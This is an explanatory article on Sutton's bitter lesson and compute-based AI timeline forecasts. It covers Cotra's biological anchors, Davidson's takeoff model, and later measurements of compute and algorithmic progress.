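# The bitter lesson in compute-based forecasts of AI timelines

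## What does the bitter lesson say, and why would it help to date future AI?

The bitter lesson is a claim about the history of artificial intelligence that the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton made in a short essay in March 2019. He argued that general methods that use more computation eventually outperform methods that rely on what people know about the task.

Compute-based forecasts start from an idea related to the bitter lesson. The forecaster estimates how much computation it would take to build a very capable system, then projects when a developer could afford that much. The usual target is transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. People connect the lesson with these forecasts because, if computation drives progress and its supply grows steadily, progress should roughly keep to a timetable. How much of that timetable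 follows from the lesson is an open question.

### Sutton's essay

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods exploiting computation are "ultimately the most effective, and by a large margin". Sutton attributed this to the exponential fall in the price of a unit of computation, a generalisation of Moore's law, which is the observation that chips get denser at a steady rate. Researchers tend to overlook this trend because their computers hardly change during a typical project. With a fixed machine, about the only way to improve a program is to put more human knowledge into it. Over a slightly longer period, far more computation becomes available, but the added knowledge often makes the program too complicated to use it.

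The same pattern repeats. Researchers build what they know into their systems, which helps at first and pleases them, but progress then flattens. The breakthrough comes from a rival approach that scales up computation, and it is bitter because it outperforms the approach researchers preferred.

Sutton gave four examples. In chess, the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. Researchers who had worked on the special structure of chess complained that brute force was not a general strategy and was not how people play. In Go, researchers made enormous efforts to avoid search, efforts that proved "irrelevant, or worse" once others applied search at scale. Learning also mattered in Go, where a program played against itself to learn a value function, an estimate of how good a position is. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA,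 the US military's research agency, statistical programs that did much more computation beat programs that drew on knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract. Deep learning later used even more computation and relied even less on human knowledge. In computer vision, neural networks with far less built-in knowledge replaced methods that looked for edges or for features researchers had designed.

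Sutton thought that two kinds of method, search and learning, can keep using more computation more or less without limit. Search tries many possibilities, such as sequences of moves, and keeps the best. Learning adjusts the program using data or experience. He advised researchers to build in only these methods of discovery and to leave out what people have already discovered. This advice is about what to work on and contains no forecast.

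### How forecasters count computation

A model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, called FLOP, that its developers use to train it. The totals are so large that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. GPT-3, the most advanced AI model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post that looks back at a well-known forecast. A machine performing 10¹⁵ operations per second would need a little over three years to do that many.

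In her forecast, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra (2020) notes that each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) in a basic neural network performs roughly one multiplication and one addition every time the network processes an input. Doubling the parameters therefore doubles the operations needed for each input, and adding training data increases the number of inputs to process.

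A scaling law is a measured relationship between a model's error and its size, data and training compute. In the simplest form, error = a × C^(−b), where C is training compute and a and b are constants that researchers fit to experiments. Extra compute then brings diminishing but predictable improvements. If b were 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute would cut the remaining error by about 11 per cent.

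Methods also improve. This algorithmic progress is measured by how much less compute developers need for the same performance. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, cites a 44-fold gain for computer vision in the years after 2012. Forecasters therefore have to project both the growth in compute and the improvement in how efficiently developers use it.

### From the lesson to a date

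To turn Sutton's lesson into a year, a forecaster needs four premises:

1. Methods that use more computation win in the long run.
2. The computation available to developers grows at a rate that forecasters can project.
3. Some reachable amount of computation is enough for transformative AI.
4. Researchers find workable algorithms soon after the computation arrives.

The arithmetic is short. Let C be the compute of today's largest training run, T the amount that would be enough, g the factor by which the largest run grows each year, and d the delay before somebody has a method that works. Then

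years to wait = log(T / C) / log(g) + d

If g is 4.5, the wait is about nine years plus d when T is a million times C, and about fourteen years plus d when T is a billion times C.

Sutton argued at length that relying on computation works best, but he only asserted that available computation keeps growing, mentioning Moore's law without figures. He gave no values for T or d, and the formula produces no result without them. Even a forecaster who supplies them carefully can be wrong. Astral Codex Ten judged Cotra's premises "impressively correct" but her conclusion twenty years too late.

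### Brooks's objection

Within a week of the essay's publication, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published *A Better Lesson*, which disputed Sutton's reading of the history. His first example was computer vision, where the successful networks were convolutional. These networks apply the same small filters across the whole picture, so that an object counts as the same object wherever it appears. People designed this property into the networks, and Brooks wrote that making a network learn it from examples would increase the computation needed for learning by many orders of magnitude.

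Brooks thought the networks performed worse where designers had built too little into them. One network trained for driving mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, an error no human makes, since people know that stop signs are red. A larger set of labelled pictures might fix this, but people have to collect and label the pictures, and they also choose the architecture and the training regime. In Brooks's view, the human ingenuity has only moved elsewhere, and Sutton did not count it.

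The chess case supports Brooks more than Sutton's account suggests, because Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov, combined search with human expertise. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen points out that it examined some 200 million positions a second at its peak and also evaluated them using roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from deep knowledge of chess. One of them, a rule about the value of a rook behind a pawn that can capture, was critical in the second game of the match.

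The best reply to Brooks is that the winning systems did contain human design, but of a kind that built in little specific knowledge. Sutton had already noted that modern vision networks use convolution and certain invariances. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) counts convolutional networks among the general-purpose inventions that put compute to use, along with the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. The assumption that an object stays the same when it moves contains much less knowledge than 8,000 judgements about chess. The amount of knowledge built in has also tended to shrink over time. Nielsen notes that DeepMind's AlphaZero later taught itself chess from the rules alone, with no hand-made features. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (Walton, 2025) explains that convolution relies on the fact that neighbouring pixels tend to be related, which fails for something like a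 QR code, and that attention, the more flexible mechanism used in transformers, copes better there.

This seems right as a defence of the long-run ranking of methods, but it is less reassuring for a forecaster. If one good design idea can save many orders of magnitude of compute, then T depends on what people think of while hardware improves. Nielsen gives an example from outside AI, the factoring of large integers, where better algorithms that came from human understanding have contributed far more than Moore's law.

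### Growth, threshold and delay

Sutton wrote that massively more computation "inevitably" becomes available. Brooks was already reporting that some chip architects saw the doubling time for a single chip stretching from one year to twenty. Nielsen expected a gradual slowdown, with perhaps a factor of a million still to come over the next few decades. Forecasters have to project spending as well as the price of computation, because developers can also buy more of it. Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If prices halve every two and a half years, as Cotra roughly assumed, cheaper computation, the cause Sutton named, contributes a factor of only about 1.3 a year. Most of the rest has to come from bigger budgets, which depend on what investors will pay for.

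Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that investors who believed the bitter lesson might be expected to put everything into more compute, but argues that uncertain returns hold them back. It predicts that compute growth will slow, although the leading companies could keep training compute rising fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their machines. Compute capacity was still growing fast in November 2026, when Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page put the past year's growth at 2.6 times.

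Forecasters have had to look outside the essay for the threshold. Sutton did not say how much computation success took even in chess and Go, where it is easy to define. Cotra uses the human brain as a guide to T, and Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* uses scaling laws to put a bound on it. The bound requires a further argument, because a scaling law describes a model's error and doesn't identify the point at which the model becomes transformative. Tom Davidson, in a report on AI takeoff for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explicitly assumes the premise that some amount of compute, possibly a huge one, would have been enough with the algorithms of 2020. *AI in 2030* projects training compute and test scores to the end of the decade but gives no date for general intelligence, because nobody knows how much more scaling it needs.

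Sutton's example of Go is the most instructive on the remaining question, the delay. By his account, Go followed the pattern of chess, "only delayed by a further 20 years". Someone in 1998 who fully understood the bitter lesson could have used it to predict correctly what sort of program would beat the best Go players, but not the year it would happen. As Nielsen complains, "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred.

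Sutton also didn't say what caused the 20-year delay. Go needed both large-scale search and learning from self-play, which the 1997 chess program had barely used. If hardware caused the delay, a forecaster with a good estimate of T could have predicted when it would end. But trends in computer prices couldn't have predicted when researchers would find a good way for programs to learn to judge positions. Probably both contributed. Nielsen guesses, admittedly without evidence, that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997, so having the right idea early may not have helped much.

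Sutton's account of speech recognition has the same gap. He wrote that the work on built-in knowledge turned out to be a waste once computers had become powerful enough "and a means was found" to exploit that power. Moore's law covers only the first of these conditions.

There is some evidence that the means tends to come quickly. According to Epoch AI's summary, one reason Cotra focuses on compute is that many algorithms behind the success of deep learning were decades old, and became competitive only when researchers had enough compute to run them. In those cases the method existed before the hardware did, so d was zero. But a list of successes can only include methods that somebody had already invented, so we can't tell from it whether transformative AI needs an idea nobody has had yet.

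### Who cites Sutton

Forecasting AI from computation is much older than Sutton's essay. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) credits the approach to Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who based their forecasts on the number of operations per second in the human brain. It dates Moravec's first prediction to 1988, 31 years before the essay.

Cotra and Davidson share Sutton's premise, but that doesn't show they got it from him. Epoch AI's summary of Cotra's case lists the old algorithms that had to wait for hardware, the fact that compute has grown much faster than algorithmic efficiency, and the evidence from scaling laws, but not Sutton's essay. Davidson's short summary of his own framework sets out its assumptions without mentioning Sutton.

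Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* quotes the opening claim of Sutton's essay in response to people who think a focus on compute neglects algorithms. It argues that the most important algorithms are the general-purpose ones that let developers use more compute. The report still calls this a key uncertainty, since capabilities could improve faster than it predicts if compute is not the bottleneck.

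## How do Cotra's and Davidson's models turn compute into dates?

The first forecasters to base AI timelines on the brain's computing power, such as Moravec and Kurzweil, asked when a computer as powerful as a human brain would be cheap. Cotra said in a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan that they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever a person can, once such a machine cost perhaps $1,000 or $10,000. Their estimates mostly fell between 2010 and 2030. Moravec's 1988 estimate was 2010 and Kurzweil's 2001 estimate was 2023, according to *Bio Anchors*, a wiki article on the debate over Cotra's report.

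Cotra thinks this method gives dates that are too early, because a computer that could run the brain's program is no use without the program. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 blog review of her report, pointed out that Japan already had a supercomputer that could do 10¹⁷ operations per second. That is about a hundred times her central estimate for the brain, yet nobody had built human-level AI. She added the computation needed to find the program by training a model. On the lowest of her three estimates for training a brain-scale neural network, the Japanese supercomputer would have to run for about three million years.

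Sutton had advised researchers to use computation to discover what they would otherwise build into their systems, and Cotra tried to estimate how much computation that would take.

### Why Cotra counted compute

Cotra chose compute partly because old algorithms had to wait for hardware and partly because of the evidence from scaling laws, but also because people can agree on how to measure it. The obvious alternative is to list what AI could do 50 years ago, 20 years ago and today, and extrapolate. She told Filan that she had heard people get very different answers this way. Some thought AI had automated 0.1 per cent of jobs, so the goal was a thousand years off, while others thought it had solved vision, motor control, hearing and language, so only a couple of years remained.

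That complaint about the alternative is fair, but it doesn't show that compute is what limits AI progress, because a forecaster can measure the wrong thing precisely.

Epoch AI gives a further reason in its summary of the report. Training one giant model is an unusually brute-force way to get transformative AI, and it resembles what developers already do. If this would work by a certain year, a method that needs less compute might work sooner. The date is therefore an upper bound, though a soft one, because a shortage of data or of suitable training environments could still cause a delay.

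### Six guesses at the threshold

Cotra's target is a model that would make the world economy grow about ten times faster if developers deployed many copies of it. She asked how much compute it would take to train one with the algorithms of 2020, and used six quantities, most of them from biology, as compute anchors. Each has its own probability distribution and a weight, which is her probability that the anchor describes the smallest amount that would be enough. These are the medians and weights that Cotra gives:

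| Anchor | What it is based on | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | A network on the scale of the brain, with feedback after about 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | As for short horizon, with feedback after about 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
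| Long-horizon neural network | As for short horizon, with feedback after about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More compute than the evolution anchor | – | 10% |

Epoch AI's summary swaps the weights of the short- and long-horizon anchors, and some of its medians differ from Cotra's by up to a factor of ten.

The lifetime and evolution anchors are simple multiplications. Cotra estimated that the brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, assuming that it has up to 10¹⁵ synapses, each firing about once a second, and that each firing counts as roughly one operation. Over 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, this comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. She multiplied this by a thousand because artificial systems learn much less efficiently than children. GPT-3, for example, trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of reading.

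To estimate the total computation done over evolution, Cotra assumed that animals with neurons have existed for 10¹⁶ seconds, that about 10²¹ were alive at any time, and that the average one did as much computation as a nematode worm, 10⁴ FLOP per second. Multiplying these gives 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The genome anchor starts from the idea that evolution searched through compact genomes rather than all possible brains. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon copy this. She also noted that a mouse's genome is about as large as a human's. If genome size set the cost, training a mouse-sized model to pick up new video games quickly would have cost only about $2.25 million, but researchers had tried to train such a model without success.

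Most of the weight, 65 per cent, goes to the three neural network anchors. For these she used a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second, which is the time it takes to process as much as a person does in one second (three or four words, for text). Cotra set F at 10¹⁶, ten times the figure for the brain, because human designs tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. P is the number of parameters. Based on existing networks, she assumed about one parameter for every 30 FLOP per subjective second, which puts P at about 3 × 10¹⁴.

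The term K × P^α is the number of data points needed in training. With α at about 0.8, a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many data points. H, the effective horizon length, sets the length of one data point. It is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse.

In the short-horizon case, H is about 32 seconds, so the model uses 10¹⁶ × 32, or about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, on each data point. The median of 10³¹ FLOP corresponds to roughly 3 × 10¹³ data points, one for every ten parameters. If each parameter needed its own data point, the total would be 10³² FLOP. The other medians do not follow exactly from the same multiplication because Cotra combined wide probability distributions rather than single numbers.

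Cotra called H, which reflects how long a model must wait for feedback on its performance, her biggest source of uncertainty. A language model gets feedback on every word it predicts. A program playing the video game StarCraft may have to wait ten minutes to find out whether it has won, and it takes years to find out whether an animal reproduces. Most useful work mixes skills with different feedback delays, and the average delay depends heavily on the mixture.

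Cotra tried a simple model in which a share q of the training data goes to the shortest skills, the same share of the remainder goes to skills ten times longer, and so on up to 32 years. The effective horizon is about 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2, so the compute needed changes by a factor of about 150,000. Nobody knew the value of q, and Cotra told Filan that no one had directly studied effective horizon length.

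Cotra's biological threshold, T, is supposed to be the amount of compute needed with the algorithms of 2020, but she admitted to Filan that someone could have made much the same estimate of the brain in 1950. She dealt with this partly by comparing current machines with their natural equivalents, such as cameras with eyes, and partly by making her distribution wide enough that ten years of algorithmic progress either way would make little difference. The wide distribution reflects the uncertainty, but very little of the evidence for T comes from the 2020 algorithms themselves.

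Cotra also gave less probability to amounts of compute that developers could already afford. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, took about 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million to train. If so little compute were enough for transformative AI, she reasoned, some company would already have built it. She ruled out everything below 10²³ FLOP and applied a penalty to larger amounts that shrank to zero at 10²⁷ FLOP. The change removed about 30 per cent of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

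Some people who expected AI within five years complained that this inference dismissed their view in advance. They had a point, because the inference works only if researchers find a workable algorithm soon after the compute becomes affordable. If the delay can last 20 years, as it did between chess and Go, the lack of transformative AI in 2020 is weak evidence about how much compute it needs.

### From the threshold to 2052

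In Cotra's model, three trends determine when a training run can reach the threshold. According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to a ceiling of 1 per cent of the GDP of the largest economy. She based the ceiling on projects such as the Manhattan Project, which cost about 0.5 per cent of US GDP at its height.

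These figures go into the formula for the waiting time, log(T / C) / log(g) + d. *Biological Anchors* reports that a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and that Cotra expected a $1 billion training run in 2025. At her rate of price decline, C, the compute used in that run, would be about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Multiplying the three trends gives a g of about 2.5 a year. With no delay (d = 0), developers reach the short-horizon median of 10³¹ FLOP after about 11 years, in 2036. They reach the medium-horizon median after about 20 years, in 2045, or somewhat later because spending hits its ceiling.

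At this rate, a tenfold error in T moves the date by only about two and a half years, whereas an error in g scales the whole wait. An estimate of T that spans some 22 orders of magnitude can therefore still produce a usable median. The reviewer in *Biological Anchors* changed the weights of the anchors, cut the spending ceiling to a tenth and slowed the fall in prices, but partly offset this with faster algorithmic progress. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065.

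Cotra's own result was a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, a 50 per cent chance by 2052 and a 78 per cent chance by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050. She thought the model gave too much probability to the early years, when regulation or other unforeseen obstacles could cause delays, and too little to the later ones, when researchers would probably have found ways to build it with less compute.

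Cotra's date is very sensitive to algorithmic progress, which was also her model's weakest input. She told Filan that she knew less about algorithmic progress than about prices or spending, and that she had "basically nothing to go on" for its limits. Astral Codex Ten later put the actual improvement at about 200 per cent a year, compared with the 30 per cent she had assumed.

### Davidson's account of takeoff

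Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, kept Cotra's distribution for T and rebuilt the part of the forecast that deals with growth. His target is AGI, which he defines as AI that could readily perform essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. He mainly asks how long takeoff lasts, from when AI could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could automate all of them. AI at the starting point could already add about $10 trillion a year to world GDP.

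Davidson measures progress by the effective compute of the largest training run:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

If 2025 software needs a tenth of the compute that 2020 software needed for the same task, each 2025 FLOP counts as ten 2020 FLOPs. Because the three quantities are multiplied together, their growth rates add.

In Davidson's model, the effective FLOP gap is how many times more effective compute AGI needs than AI that can do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks. His best guess was four orders of magnitude, and he considered anything from one to eight plausible. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about five orders of magnitude. The relation between brain size and IQ in humans suggested about two. If short-horizon training were enough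 for the first 20 per cent of tasks but the full set needed long-horizon training, the gap would be more than five. Davidson acknowledged that none of this is strong evidence.

Davidson began with a toy model that leaves out help from AI. Effective compute first grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, while companies devote a rising share of the world's AI chips to a single training run. Once that share can't rise further, growth slows to about 0.4. At an average of 0.5 a year, growing by four orders of magnitude takes eight years. A fuller model of investment, with more bottlenecks, lengthens this to 12 years.

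Adding automation shortens it to five. If AI takes over a fraction x of research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, so output rises by a factor of at least 1 / (1 − x). It can rise further because AI workers may far outnumber the people who did those tasks, but the tasks that still need people limit the increase. With Davidson's best guess for this bottleneck, output can rise by at most the cube of that factor. Automating half the tasks therefore multiplies research output by between two and eight, and automating three-quarters multiplies it by between four and 64. The extra research improves software and chips, which makes the next training run larger in effective terms, and the AI that run produces automates more tasks.

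Davidson then ran the model many times with inputs drawn at random from his ranges, and the median takeoff was three years. Part of the reduction comes from ruling out a large gap when AGI is fairly easy to train, which lowers the median gap to about 3.3 orders of magnitude and takeoff to four years. The remaining year comes from the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy. Takeoff lasted less than about ten months in a tenth of the simulations and more than 12 years in another tenth.

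The figures fall from eight years to three because each is based on a different set of assumptions, not because of new measurements. The largest single change comes from assuming that AI will speed up research.

Davidson's median year for AGI is 2043, against 2053 when he applies Cotra's framework. Both estimates use the same T, so the ten-year difference comes from other assumptions. In Cotra's framework, spending grows by only 3 per cent a year after it reaches about $200 billion, whereas Davidson lets it double about every three years until it reaches about 1 per cent of world GDP. He also includes the acceleration from automation, and the chance that developers could automate everything sooner by running their trained models with enormous amounts of compute.

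### Is the feedback loop strong enough?

By 2026 there was enough evidence for a rough test of this loop. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when progress in AI would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers, the compute and all other outside inputs stopped growing. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. In their baseline model it requires

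a + b × c > 1

Here a is the percentage change in the rate of new algorithmic improvements when existing algorithms get 1 per cent more efficient, leaving aside any help from AI. In industries from farming to semiconductors, this figure is well below 1 because good ideas get harder to find. The product b × c adds the help from AI. b measures how much AI capabilities rise when algorithms improve, and c measures how much the rate of new improvements rises when AI capabilities do.

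Cunningham and colleagues measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models. They calculate that the acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate, from the speed-ups that AI engineers report, that the gain per point has been around 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. That is below the threshold, although the figure has been rising. The estimate is also rough, and if the true gain were twice as large, it would pass the threshold.

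The result doesn't contradict Davidson's model, because money, chips and researchers all keep growing in it, so automation only has to shorten a takeoff that would happen anyway. The result does count against a stronger reading of the model, in which AI research, once partly automated, would keep accelerating by itself.

Cunningham and colleagues also draw a distinction that is more troublesome for Davidson, between narrow capabilities, such as doing well on benchmarks of AI research, and the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. In his model, a given amount of effective compute lets AI do a given share of tasks, both in research and elsewhere. If AI got much better at making algorithms more efficient but hardly better at other work, measured software progress could be rapid without bringing AGI much closer.

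### Which premises the models assume

Davidson assumes outright that methods using more computation do best and that some reachable amount of computation is enough for AGI. These are two of the four premises behind a compute-based date. He expects AGI to come from improving and scaling up present methods, not from a new paradigm.

Cotra builds her forecast on scaling up existing methods, but she puts a probability on whether a reachable amount of compute is enough for transformative AI. She gives a 90 per cent chance that the amount in the evolution anchor, or less compute, would be enough. In the remaining 10 per cent of cases, she assumes that transformative AI does not arrive this century.

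Cotra and Davidson both model the growth of compute, which Sutton took for granted. Cotra extends past trends up to a ceiling, and Davidson derives growth from spending on research, chips and training.

Cotra and Davidson both assume that workable algorithms arrive soon after the compute does, which sets d in the formula to roughly zero. They define the threshold as an amount of compute that would be enough if the experts of 2020 had two to five years to design a training run. Cotra then uses the year somebody could afford that compute as a stand-in for the year transformative AI arrives. Davidson represents every advance in algorithms as a reduction in the compute required, and lists among his model's limitations that it ignores delays and leaves out data.

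## Did compute and algorithms grow as the models assumed?

The growth rates in Cotra's and Davidson's models are the easiest parts to check, because developers have trained new AI systems for six years since Cotra's report. She was about right on how much compute a very large training run would use in 2025, but she greatly underestimated how quickly better methods would reduce the compute needed.

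### Training compute

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, estimated the training compute of 121 milestone AI systems published between 1952 and 2022. Until about 2010, training compute doubled every 17 to 29 months (about 50 per cent growth a year), roughly in line with Moore's law. After deep learning became dominant, it doubled every four to nine months (about fourfold growth a year). Chip improvement didn't speed up enough to explain the change, so most of the extra growth must have come from developers using more chips for longer.

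Sevilla and colleagues also identified a group of very large models, beginning with AlphaGo in late 2015, whose compute doubled only about every ten months. They chose the group's 16 models partly by intuition, and the slower growth may have been noise. Earlier analyses of even fewer systems had found doubling times of 3.4 months for 2012 to 2018 and more than two years for 2018 to 2020. A forecaster in 2022 could therefore have cited published evidence for growth rates from 1.4-fold to 11-fold a year.

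Later data support the faster end of the 2022 findings. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Part of that growth comes from longer training runs, which Epoch AI finds have lengthened 1.4-fold a year. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 per cent more performance each year.

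Cotra's figures implied a training run of about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, which was very close for a forecast made five years ahead. The largest run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings, for xAI's Grok 4, released that year, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

She expected spending on the largest training run to double only every two years after 2025, which already looks too slow. Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. These totals include research and serving customers, so spending on a single training run may grow more slowly, but both rates are far above the one she assumed.

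### The error in algorithmic progress

Astral Codex Ten compared the forecasts with measurements in 2026, drawing on work by John Crox, who had rerun Davidson's model with Epoch AI's data the year before. On its figures, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. The measured total combines 3.6-fold growth in compute with threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency, which the forecasters had expected to improve by only about 30 per cent a year. (The number 3.6 appears twice, once for everything the forecasters expected and once for measured compute alone.)

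Crox calculates that compute and algorithms together were expected to grow 2.5-fold a year, while their measured growth was about 12-fold. The expected figure comes from the settings of Davidson's online model, in which compute only about doubles each year at first. Crox got the measured figure by multiplying threefold algorithmic progress by Epoch AI's estimate that compute grows four- to fivefold a year.

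These differences matter because the increase in compute is so large. Astral Codex Ten puts it at 12 orders of magnitude, from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP to 10³⁵. At 3.6-fold growth a year, this takes 12 / log₁₀(3.6), or about 22 years. At 10.7-fold it takes about 12 years. Crox's two rates give 30 years and 11 years. The sources' estimates therefore differ by eight years at the growth rates the models predicted, but by only a few months at the measured rates.

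Most of the error came from the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. If Cotra and Davidson had used the measured rate and changed nothing else, the 22 years would have fallen to about 13.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019. They measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012. The compute required halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 70 per cent a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate, with a halving every two to three years. She reasoned that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, whereas nobody had yet built a transformative model to optimise. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement.

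Both steps lowered the estimate, but the figure she started from was already too low. Astral Codex Ten explains that measured progress can differ tenfold between tasks. Matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already made the obvious improvements, while frontier models still had a lot of room to improve.

Cotra spread her estimate of the compute threshold over many orders of magnitude but used a single rate each for algorithmic progress and falling prices. Before the error was clear, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that this made the model overconfident. The model gave little weight to the possibility that progress would be much faster than she expected every year.

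### How firm is the threefold figure?

Compute is fairly easy to count, but researchers have to infer algorithmic progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale and fitted the equation

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed to reach the same capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k).

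To estimate k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family, since models in the same generation share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168 and b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute required fell about sixfold a year. However, using k from Llama 2 alone gives fourfold and using k from Llama 3.1 alone gives twentyfold, and each of these values is based on only four models.

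Other estimates vary even more. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute that any model has used to reach each capability level. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives a best guess of tenfold a year and an 80 per cent range of two- to fiftyfold. Epoch's estimate includes the training that developers do after a model has learned to predict text, which the older threefold estimate left out.

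The true rate may also be lower. Many statistical estimates assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. If those with the most compute also have the best methods, the estimates can wrongly attribute some gains to the passage of time. Parker Whitfill, an economist at MIT, argued that with this corrected, growth could be as much as nine times slower than the threefold estimate. At that extreme, Cotra's 30 per cent would not have been too low.

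That extreme seems unlikely, because several methods agree on improvements of at least a few times a year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) themselves estimate about 3.5-fold in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. The direction of Cotra's error is therefore fairly clear, but its size is uncertain. Even the 10.7-fold total is less precise than it looks. Multiplying the latest fivefold figure for compute by threefold algorithmic progress gives 15-fold, and using tenfold progress gives 50-fold.

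### What the rerun of Davidson's model changes

Crox started from the online version of Davidson's model, which gave 2040 as the date for full automation of the economy. Epoch AI's growth rates alone moved that date to late 2034. Astral Codex Ten overstates the effect of these measurements when it reports that the model gives a date of 2030 for AGI once Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers.

The rest of the change came from lowering the compute requirement for full automation. Crox guessed that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks, and estimated that they had used about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute, relative to the algorithms of 2022. In Davidson's model, going from 1 per cent automation to 100 per cent takes about six orders of magnitude more effective compute. Starting at 2.5 per cent leaves a little over five, so the requirement fell to about 2 ×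 10³² FLOP, from 10³⁶ in the original.

With both changes, the model gave late 2028. Crox also built three scenarios, in two of which growth in compute and algorithms slowed. His average across the three was 2030.

Crox drew on tests of AI research skills to choose the 2.5 per cent figure, but admitted that it was hard to ground in data and considered values from 1 to 10 per cent. His most aggressive scenario combined 10 per cent with a smaller remaining gap and no slowdown in growth. In it, AI automated all tasks by the end of 2026, which was plainly too early. The measurements support a date several years earlier than Davidson's, but they support a date around 2030 only if Crox's guess about automation is roughly right.

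### If compute growth slows around 2030

All these calculations assume that compute keeps growing at recent rates, but that growth will be harder to sustain as training runs get larger. Epoch AI argues that it makes little economic sense to train a model for more than about nine months, a limit that frontier runs should reach around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer and developers didn't compensate with more chips, growth would slow from fivefold a year to about 3.6-fold.

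Power is another limit. Crox expected energy to become a serious constraint once a training run needed about 10²⁹ FLOP, 200 times Grok 4's total. If training compute grew fivefold a year, developers would reach that level around the end of 2028. Gigawatt-scale data centres also take about two years to build.

The supply of chips also limits how fast the labs' compute can grow. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Their compute can grow faster than the world's total for a while if they take a larger share of it. If their compute quadruples each year while the total triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent within five. After that, their compute can only grow as fast as the total.

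To sustain fourfold growth at that point, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from about $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Growth in new chip capacity has already slowed, from roughly sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

Borrowing is less of a problem for now. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind an Anthropic building programme, which the company announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders agreed to this partly because Broadcom and Google, which profit from the equipment, promised to cover some of the losses if the payments stopped. This shows that lenders will finance tens of billions of dollars ahead of revenue, but it is weak evidence of whether they would finance trillions.

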